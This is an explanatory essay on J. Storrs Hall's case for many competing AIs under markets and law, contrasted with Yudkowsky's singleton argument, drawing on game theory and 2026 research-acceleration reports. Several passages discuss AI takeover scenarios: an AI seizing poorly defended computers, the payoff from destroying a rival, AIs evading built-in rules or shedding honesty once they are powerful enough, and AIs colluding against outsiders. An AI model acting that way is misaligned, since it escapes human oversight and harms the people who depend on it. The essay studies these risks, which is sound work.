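# J. Storrs Hall's case for many competing AIs under markets and law

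## Hall's position and the case for a single Friendly AI

J. Storrs Hall is an American computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher. Between 2000 and 2009 he argued that advanced AI would arrive as a large population of machines with different makers and different goals, and that such a population could come to behave well. Repeated dealings would reward honest machines, while trade, law and dispersed power would restrain the others. He also wanted builders to give their machines a conscience from the start. The main opposing view came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit. Yudkowsky expected one machine to pull so far ahead that nothing could restrain it, so the outcome would depend entirely on its initial goals.

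### Hall and his writings

Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in computer science from Rutgers University in 1994, a research fellowship at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing from 1998, and the presidency of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, in 2009 and 2010. His best-known invention is Utility Fog, a proposed swarm of tiny robots that would act together as a material. His work on "agoric" computing, in which the parts of a program trade for resources as if in a market, is more relevant to his views about AI. He came up with the idea independently in the mid-1980s and later built a design program that combined it with simulated evolution. His ethics for machines also relies on markets and evolution.

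*Ethics for Machines* (Hall, 2000) set out the moral theory behind Hall's argument. His position and the rival one developed in the same small circle. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, chairman of the Foresight Institute, strongly recommended Hall's paper, according to the institute's notice *"Ethics for Machines" paper*. Drexler also praised the rival program's founding text, *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which was released in June 2001.

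In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (March 2006), Hall called runaway AI "quite possibly" the first of the big problems to arrive, because it did not have to wait for molecular manufacturing. That December he reused the title *Ethics for Machines* for a lecture to the Terasem Movement in Florida on which traits a machine would keep as it redesigned itself. His book *Beyond AI* and a journal paper, "Self-improving AI: An Analysis", followed in 2007. The book's twentieth chapter, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, contains most of his argument about many AIs. Hall sounded calmer about runaway AI there, and thought a full decade would most likely pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than people.

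Hall went further in a series of essays for the Foresight Institute, which began on 10 February 2009 with *Singularity, part 1*. A week later, in *Singularity, part 3*, he used a growth calculation to argue that an AI improving itself alone would fall behind the general market. Yudkowsky replied in the comments. In *Singularity, part 5*, Hall predicted that a self-improving AI would resemble the scientific community, only faster.

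The 2011 anthology *Machine Ethics* reprinted Hall's 2000 paper along with a second chapter by him, "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines", and he was still lecturing on machine responsibility in 2013. His later book *Where Is My Flying Car?* is mainly about why progress in energy and transport stalled. His argument for many AIs therefore predates modern language models and does not show what he thinks of them.

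### Goals and power are separate questions

A singleton is a single decision-making order at the highest level, with no rival able to challenge it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Singletons Rule OK*, gave several examples: a superintelligence with advanced technology that nobody else has, a federated world government with its own military, or a "galactic operating system" that an 80% majority of the population could control. Bostrom also counts a shared moral code if it includes the means of its own enforcement. Under this broad definition, a body of law that bound every AI would be a singleton even with nobody in charge of it, which narrows the disagreement between Hall and his opponents.

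Hall forecast a future in which several powerful AIs, or groups of them, coexist and none rules the rest. Later writers call this a multipolar outcome, a term Hall did not use.

In a hard takeoff, one AI improves itself very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the extreme versions that Hall set out to rebut, the AI appears virtually overnight and achieves universal dominance. Such a takeoff is one route to a singleton, but states could also create one without AI, by merging into a world government.

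Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI whose goals are designed to be good for people and to stay so. The definition covers an AI's goals but not how many such AIs there are or how much power each has, so a hundred Friendly AIs could in principle share a world, and a singleton could be a tyrant. Yudkowsky connected Friendly AI with a singleton because he thought AI progress would probably give one machine the option of taking over. He illustrated that machine's choice with made-up numbers: sharing technology and trading might bring it 10 units of whatever it values, and taking over the universe 1,000. An AI indifferent to people would take the 1,000 and use the atoms in human bodies for its own purposes.

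Hall gave a reason to doubt that well-meaning AIs would automatically get along. Two machines might both aim for the good of humanity but understand it very differently. Each would then prefer to control a given resource itself, and so would have a kind of self-interest, whatever its makers intended.

### Forecast, preference and conscience

Hall predicted that a wide variety of AIs with differing goals would appear in the coming decades, and that no person, group or school of thought would control the process. He based this forecast on who was paying for AI research. Armies do not want machines that question orders on moral grounds, he wrote in *Beyond AI*, and companies mostly want profit, so neither would adopt a common philanthropic code such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

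Hall thought it almost certain that somebody would build a "superhuman psychopath", probably within two decades. He also thought that even if some builders gave their AIs a moral character, plenty of other AIs would be selfish or worse.

Hall preferred many powers to one. He based this on the political history of the twentieth century, in which, as he wrote in 2006, regimes under one person or a small group carried out most government killings.

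Hall also proposed that builders give their machines a conscience, by which he meant both an inborn moral faculty in the architecture of the mind and an ethic learned from a surrounding culture. Children are born ready to learn a grammar and pick up whichever one they hear, and Hall thought that people learn moral codes in much the same way. A moral code, on his account, is a set of rules that people obey against their own apparent interest and common sense. Such rules survive because the societies that follow them tend to prosper, and other societies then imitate them. A code can therefore guide people better than their own judgment, since it reflects long-term effects that none of them has worked out.

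Hall believed that AIs would evolve their own moral codes in the long run, but he did not want to wait. Many societies of AIs would first die off because they wasted too much of their time fighting one another, and only later would those with sounder habits prosper. An AI at least as smart as its makers should be able to follow this reasoning and see that a conscience is worth having.

In 2006 Hall compared the right environment for AIs to a foraging tribe or a Victorian small town, where everyone is constantly watched. Being moral is easier there than pretending to be, because pretending takes extra effort and can fail. Hall was therefore relying on both conscience and environment. Conscience would guide the machines whose makers had included one, and the environment would have to deal with the rest.

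### Why not simply program AIs to protect people?

In 2000, Hall rejected the use of instructions that force an AI to treat humans as a special case. Such instructions work only as long as the AI never finds a way around them, and the AI is smarter than the humans. It could exploit a loophole, reinterpret the instruction or reprogram itself. Hall made a similar complaint about philosophers' theories of justice. Some futurists were counting on redistribution to feed people once robots did all the work, but he predicted that ultraintelligent beings would quickly discard any theory that was both flawed and "obviously rigged for our benefit". He wanted a universal ethics that was as valuable to machines as to people, so that the machines would have their own reasons to keep it.

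In the Terasem lecture, Hall described a deeper version of the problem. He imagined a simplified mind with a world model, which predicts the results of each possible action, and a utility function, which scores them. The AI picks the action with the best score. It can improve its world model as scientists do, by testing predictions against what happens. It has no comparable test for its utility function, because it can judge a new one only by the old one. Meanwhile, its understanding of the world may change so much that the concepts its makers used to write the old goals no longer apply.

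Hall looked for invariants, traits that a machine would keep through any number of redesigns because they remain useful to it. He listed a love of knowledge, self-interest, an ability to guarantee its own trustworthiness, and a long planning horizon. He included self-interest because a creature that cares what happens to it has a reason to fear retaliation.

How much of this counts against Friendly AI depends on how the protection is built in. A machine with other goals may have reason to evade a rule attached to it. But Friendly AI calls for a machine whose own goal is human welfare, so it would have no other goal to serve by evading the rule. The problem of changing concepts is harder to dismiss, since a machine could sincerely pursue "welfare" in a sense that would horrify its makers. Hall's remedy also has a gap, because none of the invariants on his list mentions people. A machine could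 value knowledge, plan far ahead and keep every promise to other machines while caring nothing about humans.

### The case for a singleton

Yudkowsky made his case on 30 November 2008, in a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The day before, Hanson had warned in *Total Tech Wars* (2008) that people who expect a winner-take-all contest may come to treat everyone else as an enemy. Yudkowsky replied that to him, the future without a singleton was the "obviously abhorrent" one. His reasons do not depend on a hard takeoff.

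One of them is the need for defense. If many agents have full control over matter and any of them can attack any other, they all have to devote substantial resources to protection and deterrence. A single authority would not need to do this, so those resources could support good lives instead.

Competition can also erode values. Suppose space has no central system of property rights, so whoever reaches a resource first gets it. A settler that stops to enjoy what it has will spread more slowly than one that converts everything it captures into more settlers. Eventually, most living agents will descend from the second kind, whatever the founders valued. Yudkowsky took this scenario from Hanson's own papers, in which Hanson calls the race "burning the cosmic commons".

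Hall accepted much of the premise. He said in the Terasem lecture that once AIs help design their successors, an AI that favors its own ideas will have an evolutionary edge, and machines will come under strong pressure toward self-interest. He was more hopeful about the result because he pictured AIs competing in an economy, where a machine can multiply by being useful enough that people buy more copies. A race for unowned territory doesn't reward usefulness in this way. However, selection for self-interest needs many generations to work, and expansion might be finished before then. A population that doubled at each step would match the number of stars in the observable universe, roughly 10 to the power of 22, after about 73 doublings, which may be too few for selection to replace the founders' values.

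Yudkowsky's next reason is that a world can't really abolish slavery or child abuse without some way to stop agents from using their computers for certain things. He imagined a serial killer's descendant who owns a star's worth of computing power, runs an immense population of captive minds on it, and can hold off any rescuers. Neighbors might join forces against such an owner without any central authority, but they would first have to find out what the machines were computing, and then be willing to accept the losses of a fight. An authority able to stop the torturer could also stop anyone from building a second, hostile superintelligence, so one well-made AI could permanently end a danger that a world of many powers would face again with each new AI.

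The traditional objection to a single powerful AI is that absolute power corrupts. Yudkowsky answered that this is a lesson about humans, who evolved to want dominance and to abuse it, and that a designed mind would have those drives only if its design included them. Hall is poorly placed to object, because he argued in *Beyond AI* that AIs could do without the human instincts for status and personal dominance, although he also expected companies and armies to build in motives just as bad. Yudkowsky did not think the rest was easy. Someone still has to work out how to build such a mind, and everyone else has to trust its builders. If they get it wrong, no rival remains to correct the mistake, which seems to me the strongest reason for wanting several powers.

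*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "If they get it wrong, no rival remains to correct the mistake, which is the strongest reason for wanting several powers."*

Hanson granted that people might want a singleton if they could choose the sort, but his own concern was that creating one might require a war. If new AIs cannot easily take over the world, a project that announces a plan to do so could provoke serious conflict for nothing. Yudkowsky hoped to reduce the conflict with "coherent extrapolated volition", his proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Rival teams would then have less reason to fight over whose politics the AI would enforce.

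Yudkowsky also said that if AIs turned out to improve too slowly for any of them to take over, he would want uploads, which are human minds copied into computers, to set up a central constitutional authority under majority control. His support for a central authority therefore does not depend on a hard takeoff. He allowed, however, that something short of a singleton might be enough if the future had certain stable protections everywhere.

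Hall argues that a population of AIs can supply such protections without a ruler. His argument depends on three claims. The first is that no single AI will outgrow the others so far that it can ignore them. The second is that self-interested AIs do better by cooperating than by cheating. The third is that the institutions that keep AIs honest with one another will also protect people, who will be weaker than the machines.

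## Whether one AI would outgrow all the others

In his third essay for the Foresight Institute, Hall asked whether a newly built AI with human-level ability should work on its own code and hardware, or sell its labor and spend the income on improvements made by others. He concluded that selling its labor would always be the better choice.

### Trade or self-improvement

Hall estimated that about 1% of the US population were scientists or engineers and that about 1% of those worked in fields related to cognitive science, or roughly 30,000 people. He assumed that these people together improved AI at the pace of Moore's Law, the trend for computer chips to double in capacity every year or two. He did not state the rate, but his figures fit capacity growing as e^(0.6t), where t is the time in years, or a doubling about every 14 months.

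A growth rate of 0.6 divided among 30,000 people is 0.00002 per person. An AI as able as one researcher would therefore improve itself by about 0.002% in a year of full-time work, while the hardware on sale improved by about 80%. Hall thought such an AI would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. Likewise, an AI good at designing hardware should sell its designs and buy its software.

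Hall tested this using assumptions that favored the lone AI. He had assumed that an AI that had to pay its own expenses could put about 10% of its resources into improving itself. Even if it used all of them, and only 300 researchers were behind all the progress in the field, it would gain 0.2% a year by its own efforts.

An AI that keeps buying hardware also gets bigger, so it might eventually be able to make progress on its own. At Hall's rate of growth, it would match 30,000 researchers after about 17 years. But once a human-level AI cost less than a human worker, more and more artificial minds would join the research, and progress would speed up for every buyer. This would keep delaying the point at which the AI would do better alone. Hall compared the AI to a customer of the chipmaker Intel, who may get better at making chips while Intel also improves.

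Hall compares an AI that does everything itself with one that only trades. An AI, or the company that owns it, can also do both. It can buy whatever the market offers, spend the rest of its income on research, and keep the results secret. It would then never fall behind the market, and its private discoveries could put it ahead.

### Five billion human equivalents

Hall also estimated how fast AIs could improve if they took over the research. He imagined that the 30,000 researchers build an AI able to do their job, make 30,000 copies of it and resign, using their salaries to rent servers for the copies. As computers get cheaper, the same salaries pay for more computing. The AIs also improve their own software, which Hall assumed would advance about as fast as hardware. The two growth rates of 0.6 add up to 1.2, so the number of human equivalents after t years is

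N(t) = 30,000 × e^(1.2t)

After ten years this gives about 4.9 billion, which Hall rounded to 5 billion. The number grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, an increase of about 230%, which Hall loosely described as 300% growth. The total depends heavily on the assumed pace. If hardware and software each doubled every 18 months, a common version of Moore's Law, ten years would produce only about 310 million human equivalents.

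Hall called his growth rate an upper bound and expected the real rate to be lower, because most technologies slow down as they mature and the slowest-improving part of a computer holds back the rest. However, his numbers do not support the bound. He credited each researcher with adding 0.00002 to the annual growth rate, yet he kept the rate fixed while the number of researchers rose from 30,000 to 5 billion. If each new AI researcher added as much as the old ones, the number of researchers, N, would follow dN/dt = 0.00002 × N² and reach infinity after about 20 months. Infinite growth is impossible, but Hall's bound holds only if research gets harder about as fast as the research workforce grows, and he gave no argument that it would.

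### Researchers who run on their own chips

In a short comment under the essay, Yudkowsky referred readers to his earlier debate with Hanson. He recommended the post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which works through a similar case.

Yudkowsky wrote that Intel's engineers used computers but their brains ran at a constant speed. He guessed that giving them computers from ten years in the future would hardly have changed how fast they worked. He then imagined the engineers as software running on the chips they designed. Suppose that chip speed doubles after every 18 months of the engineers' work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work takes nine calendar months, and the one after that takes four and a half. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years.

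Let y be the working time that the engineers have experienced, and let chip speed be e^y. Faster chips give the engineers more working time per calendar year, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at a finite time C, so chip speed grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen. Physics limits how fast computers can be, and he had assumed that robots and sensors would speed up along with the engineers, so that experiments would not hold them back. Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest growth models include. He pointed out that several factors can reinforce one another without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving programs would stall. For example, a compiler, which translates code into a form that a machine can run, may speed itself up once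 and then gain nothing more.

Whether one AI would outgrow all the others depends largely on how quickly research gets harder. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a finding by economists that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving only because the industry put far more labor and money into them. Thorstad expects AI research to face the same problem, so he doubts that runaway growth could last.

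The figure is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's scenario than it looks. If chips doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. Each doubling would also double the capacity of researchers who ran on the chips, which is far more than the extra 14% needed for the next one.

 

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. For example, faster thinking may do little to shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory.

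### Fast growth without a single winner

Yudkowsky's example speeds up a whole economy, which does not by itself put one AI ahead of the rest. Hanson focused on the difference between general growth and one project pulling ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the collected edition of their exchange, opens with his imaginary company UberTool. UberTool uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries.

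Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team hoped to use its tools to develop better ones, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

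Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, also argued from the history of AI that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than people feared. Learning programs such as Eurisko made good progress at first and then stalled. Science as a whole has kept advancing, even though individual scientists often get stuck in a mistaken way of looking at a problem. Others with different biases can get past the obstacle, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift.

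But one owner might be able to afford such a community. Hall himself expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, a machine that cost the same would run the same software 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. It could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did too little to speed up making new tools. An AI that improved its own ability to do research could get a much larger return. Hanson had already listed conditions that keep competitors close together, including information leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added that AI projects with different values would have less reason to share their work than Engelbart had, and that an AI which seized poorly defended computers could keep its rivals out of them.

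A lead also matters more when growth is faster. At Hall's upper rate, a developer six months behind would have about 55% of the leader's capacity. If growth were ten times as fast, it would have about 0.25%.

### Are the best improvements for sale?

Hall's AI accountant can keep up only if the best improvements are on the market. The leading laboratories now sell access to some models while keeping stronger ones for themselves. One example is Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. On a general index of capabilities, it was only about a month of progress ahead. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have held it back because it was specialized, because it was dangerous, or because releasing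 it would help competitors.

Secrecy also covers research methods. Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A buyer on Hall's market could not get improvements kept secret this way at any advertised price.

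The laboratories sell their work to pay for growth, much as Hall recommended. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue lets them buy more computing power. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so trade can widen the gap between rivals as well as narrow it. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up that pace.

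### The evidence of 2026

Hall predicted in 2007 that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, he guessed that in the 2020s machines would be able to learn new tasks as people do. His date has held up better than his prediction about which jobs AI would do first, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

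As part of his economic argument, Hall reasoned that if programming came easily to machines, AI tools would already have made human programmers far more productive. He saw no such jump in 2009 and took this as evidence against rapid self-improvement. That evidence is now gone, but he also expected any advance in automatic programming to reach human programmers quickly as a tool, and developers do sell such tools widely.

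METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include models from other laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Outsiders who saw only public models could therefore miss a growing lead.

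Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts. If Anthropic had really doubled its pace while Google had not, the gap between them would tend to widen. But on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI was helping scientists build its successors. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, so neither account describes an AI improving itself alone.

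Some of the acceleration has also been shared across the field. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. When many developers adopt an improvement, the whole field speeds up, but none of them gains a lasting lead from it.

Judging by public models, followers appear to be months behind the leaders rather than years. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The true gap may be larger, because this comparison leaves out what the leaders have not released.

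### Do copies count as many AIs?

The 5 billion human equivalents in Hall's scenario all descend from copies of one AI. They would have many owners, because 30,000 former researchers pay for them. If one company owned them all, they might amount to a single power.

Whether copies of an AI count as many powers or one depends partly on what they want. If each wants resources for itself, their interests conflict as soon as they run separately, just as identical twins can both want the same house. If they all want the same result, such as the largest possible profit for their owner, they can disagree only about how to get it. A billion copies of that kind would form a singleton if no outside rival could challenge them. If copies with a shared goal count as one power, the number of powers at the frontier today may be closer to the number of leading laboratories than to the number of AIs in use.

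Hall was willing to count many minds as one. In his fifth essay for the Foresight Institute, he imagined 100,000 high-end human equivalents, each running 100 times faster than a person and all connected inside a robot's head, and called the result "a hyperhuman intellect". He added that those humans could have understood anything it did, given enough centuries. A rival competing with the robot would not have that much time.

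Hall's account of science gives a better reason to doubt that an army of copies would win. If a research community succeeds because its members have different biases, copies of one mind may fall behind a more varied market because they share the same blind spots. But an owner could train copies on different problems and give them different hunches while keeping their goals the same, so they could gain the variety that helps research without becoming independent of one another.

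## Why self-interested AIs might cooperate with one another

Hall's argument that selfish AIs would learn to cooperate rests on experiments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 with small computer programs. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat without knowing what the other will do. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) reports that each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 5 points and the other player got nothing.

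A player scores more by cheating, whatever the other player does. Cheating earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a cheater. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same players play the game repeatedly. Repetition doesn't help them cooperate if they know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation has a chance only if the players might always meet again.

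### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated game. He received 14 entries, added one that moved at random, and had each program play 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. The winner was the simplest entry, tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It averaged 504 points a game, compared with 600 each for two players who always cooperate and 200 each for two who always cheat.

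Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to cheat. The eight nice entries averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. An entry called JOSS shows why the others did worse. It played tit for tat but cheated without provocation about 10% of the time. Against the real tit for tat, two of these cheats led both programs to cheat in every round after the 25th. JOSS won that game by 241 points to 236, but both scores were very low.

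Axelrod sent entrants to his second tournament a detailed analysis of the first. He received 62 entries from six countries. Each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the end. Tit for tat won again. Of the top 15 programs, 14 were nice, compared with one of the bottom 15.

Axelrod then simulated evolution by giving each program a share of the next generation in proportion to its score. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top 15 that cheated, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. Once those programs died out, HARRINGTON died out too. After 1,000 generations, tit for tat was the most common program and was still growing the fastest.

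### How much the future must count

The result depends on how likely the players are to meet again. Let w be the continuation probability, the chance that each round is followed by another. A player who gets 1 point in every round can expect 1 + w + w² + … points in total, which equals 1/(1 − w).

In a population where everyone plays tit for tat, each player expects to score 3/(1 − w) with a partner. Because tit for tat responds only to the partner's last move, a newcomer's best chance of doing better is either to always cheat or to alternate between cheating and cooperating.

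- Always cheating earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). This is no better than 3/(1 − w) if w is at least 1/2.
- Alternating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − w²). This is no better than 3/(1 − w) if w is at least 2/3.

Tit for tat therefore resists every invader if w is at least 2/3, meaning that a game lasts at least three rounds on average.

A population of cheats is also stable, whatever the value of w, because a lone cooperator finds nobody to cooperate with. Cooperators can still get in if they arrive together. At w = 0.9, two cheats expect 10 points each from their dealings, and two tit-for-tat players expect 30. A tit-for-tat player who meets a cheat loses the first round and expects 9. If a proportion p of the newcomers' dealings are with one another, they do better than the cheats when

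30p + 9(1 − p) > 10

This holds once p is above 1/21, or about 5%. With games as long as those in the second tournament, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

Unlike nice players, cheats gain nothing by arriving as a group. Nice players already get 3 points a round from one another, the most that any strategy can average against its own kind. Axelrod compared this to a ratchet because cooperation is difficult to start but tends to stay once established.

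### The moral ladder and mutual admiration societies

Hall saw a pattern in these simulations that he called the moral ladder. In many cases, the strategy that succeeds in a population is slightly nicer than that population's average. Its success makes the population nicer, which allows an even nicer strategy to succeed. The later strategies would not have survived among the cheats at the start. Hall wanted to teach AIs this principle directly, so they would not have to learn it through a long series of betrayals.

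Cooperation can also decline. A more forgiving program, which cheats only after the other player has cheated twice in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament. It came 24th in the second because some entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving players. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, describes another way cooperation can decline. Among tit-for-tat players, a player who always cooperates does as well as everyone else, so such players can become common by chance. Cheats who appear later then have many players to exploit. An AI that followed Hall's advice and was always a little nicer than its neighbors could contribute to this.

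Hall expected trustworthy AIs to find one another and form "mutual admiration societies", which correspond to Axelrod's clusters of cooperators. People do this too, but Hall thought AIs would do it more reliably because they could track far more individuals in much greater detail. Better tracking raises p, the share of a cooperator's dealings that are with other cooperators. In the example above, p needs to be only about 5%.

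### Long lives and constant observation

An AI need not die of old age, so it can expect to live with the consequences of its actions. "Forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed," Hall wrote. He also expected AIs to plan further ahead as they improved. Early chess programs would take a pawn with the queen because they didn't look one move further and see that they would lose the queen. Hall thought cheating among intelligent minds was the same kind of mistake, since somebody would probably discover it later.

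In Axelrod's terms, w is the chance of meeting the same partner again. A long life raises w, but an AI can run for centuries without assuring its partners that they will deal with it again. It might change its name or act through a fresh copy, or its owner might soon replace it with a new version. Axelrod describes how customers of a failing manufacturer suddenly find faults in its goods and stop paying, because they don't expect to need it again. An AI close to retirement could expect similar treatment, and would have little reason to behave better itself.

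Observation can make up for some of this, which supports the small-town scrutiny that Hall recommended in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*. Axelrod's model leaves this effect out, because his players know only how their partner has treated them. Suppose an AI deals with 100 others and can gain 2 points by cheating one. If the others find out, all 100 refuse to cooperate with it for one round, and it gets 1 point from each instead of 3, a loss of 200 points. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 1%. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which a third party returns a good or bad turn. According to Sigmund, the biologist Richard Alexander considered it the basis of all moral systems.

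### Open-source honesty

Axelrod's players could not make binding promises. Hall proposed that AIs make them by publishing the source code of their utility functions, so others could check that the AIs were trustworthy. He called this idea open-source honesty. An AI could still keep its knowledge of the world private.

Game theorists have studied a similar idea in games between programs that can read each other's code. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Two copies of it will cooperate even if they play only one round. Neither player can gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the change and cheat as well. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. A single stray character would end cooperation based on exact matching, so more flexible programs cooperate if they can prove that the other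 will cooperate with them.

These results apply to programs short enough for a reader to work out what they will do. Today's leading AIs are neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training. A reader can't find a goal in any one of those numbers, as they could in a line of Hall's utility function. Anyone who has the weights can run the network and watch what it does, but nobody can test it in every situation, so it may pass every test and still behave badly elsewhere.

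The weights also contain the network's knowledge, so an AI of this kind could not publish its goals without revealing the rest. A rival could then search the published copy for weaknesses. Other AIs would also need proof that the published network was the one they were dealing with.

### Would these traits survive self-improvement?

An AI that can rewrite itself could delete its good habits, so Hall relied on his invariants, which are traits that stay useful to the AI. He thought an AI that understood game theory was unlikely to see forgetting it as an improvement. Similarly, an AI that can prove its honesty gets partners that others cannot, so it would keep that ability.

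Hall argued that the thirst for revenge makes people's threats credible. Hunting down a wrongdoer often leaves the victim worse off, but potential wrongdoers know that an angry victim may do it anyway. A self-improving AI could edit out such strong emotions, so its threats would need some other backing.

The weakness of this argument is that an AI keeps such traits only while they are useful. Game theory also explains when cheating is advantageous. An AI that can still prove its honesty may stop doing so once it no longer needs partners. Hall's reasoning therefore shows why an AI would stay trustworthy among equals, but it applies much less to an AI more powerful than all the others.

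Hall wanted builders to supply these traits from the start, and thought AIs could begin better than children do. He argued that children start out selfish because their genes cannot be matched in advance to the kind of society they will be born into, and selfishness is the safest start in a rough one. AIs could start out nice and learn "the arts of selfishness and revenge" only if they had to. This is close to tit for tat, and Axelrod's mathematics supports Hall here. Populations of cheats and populations of cooperators can both be stable, so the outcome depends heavily on which kind the builders start with.

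### When one player can end the game

Hall conceded that AIs might differ in ability far more than people do, and that an early lead in gathering resources could widen the gap. He wrote that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favors. Axelrod's model excludes this problem by assuming that no player can eliminate another or leave the game.

The following illustration is not Hall's. Suppose that w is 0.9, so lasting cooperation is worth 30 points and lasting mutual cheating is worth 10. One player can also try to destroy the other and take everything, which is worth 100. If the attack fails, the two cheat each other from then on. With a chance of success q, attacking pays when

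100q + 10(1 − q) > 30

or when q is above about 22%. If victory were worth 1,000 points, a chance of about 2% would be enough.

A longer planning horizon doesn't deter this kind of attack. If w rises to 0.99, cooperation is worth 300 points and mutual cheating 100, but victory is worth 1,000 because the winner benefits from it for ten times as long, so the threshold stays at 22%. Patience discourages cheating when the victim can retaliate later, which a destroyed victim cannot do. The victim's allies could still deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed or by making failure worse for the attacker. Hall's argument therefore depends on no AI pulling so far ahead that even a coalition cannot threaten it.

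### Bad bargains, mistakes and collusion

Even among equals, repeated play can lead to bad outcomes. The folk theorems show that if players care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In Axelrod's game, a player can always secure at least 1 point a round by cheating, so an arrangement that gives each player only slightly more than 1 point could last.

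Suppose one player cheats every other round while its partner always cooperates. The cheater averages about 4 points a round and its partner about 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual cheating, then at w = 0.9 the partner does best to keep cooperating. Unequal arrangements can therefore be as stable as fair ones. Sigmund notes that the number of stable norms is extremely large, which makes it hard to predict which one a population will adopt.

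Mistakes also lower tit-for-tat players' scores. If one of two players cheats by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns cheating. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead both to cheat in every round. Over a very long game, the players average only 2.25 points a round, however rare the mistakes are.

Game theorists have found ways to keep a mistake from setting off repeated retaliation. In "contrite" tit for tat, a player that cheated by mistake accepts its punishment without hitting back, and cooperation resumes within two rounds. But this strategy fails if a player wrongly believes that the other has cheated, because both then punish each other, each believing it is justified. AIs that watch one another closely may make fewer such errors, though they could still misinterpret what they see.

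Cooperation between AIs can also be bad for everyone else. Axelrod pointed out that two companies that keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. He also studied the trenches of the First World War, where small units that faced each other for long periods often defied their own commanders by holding their fire as long as the enemy did.

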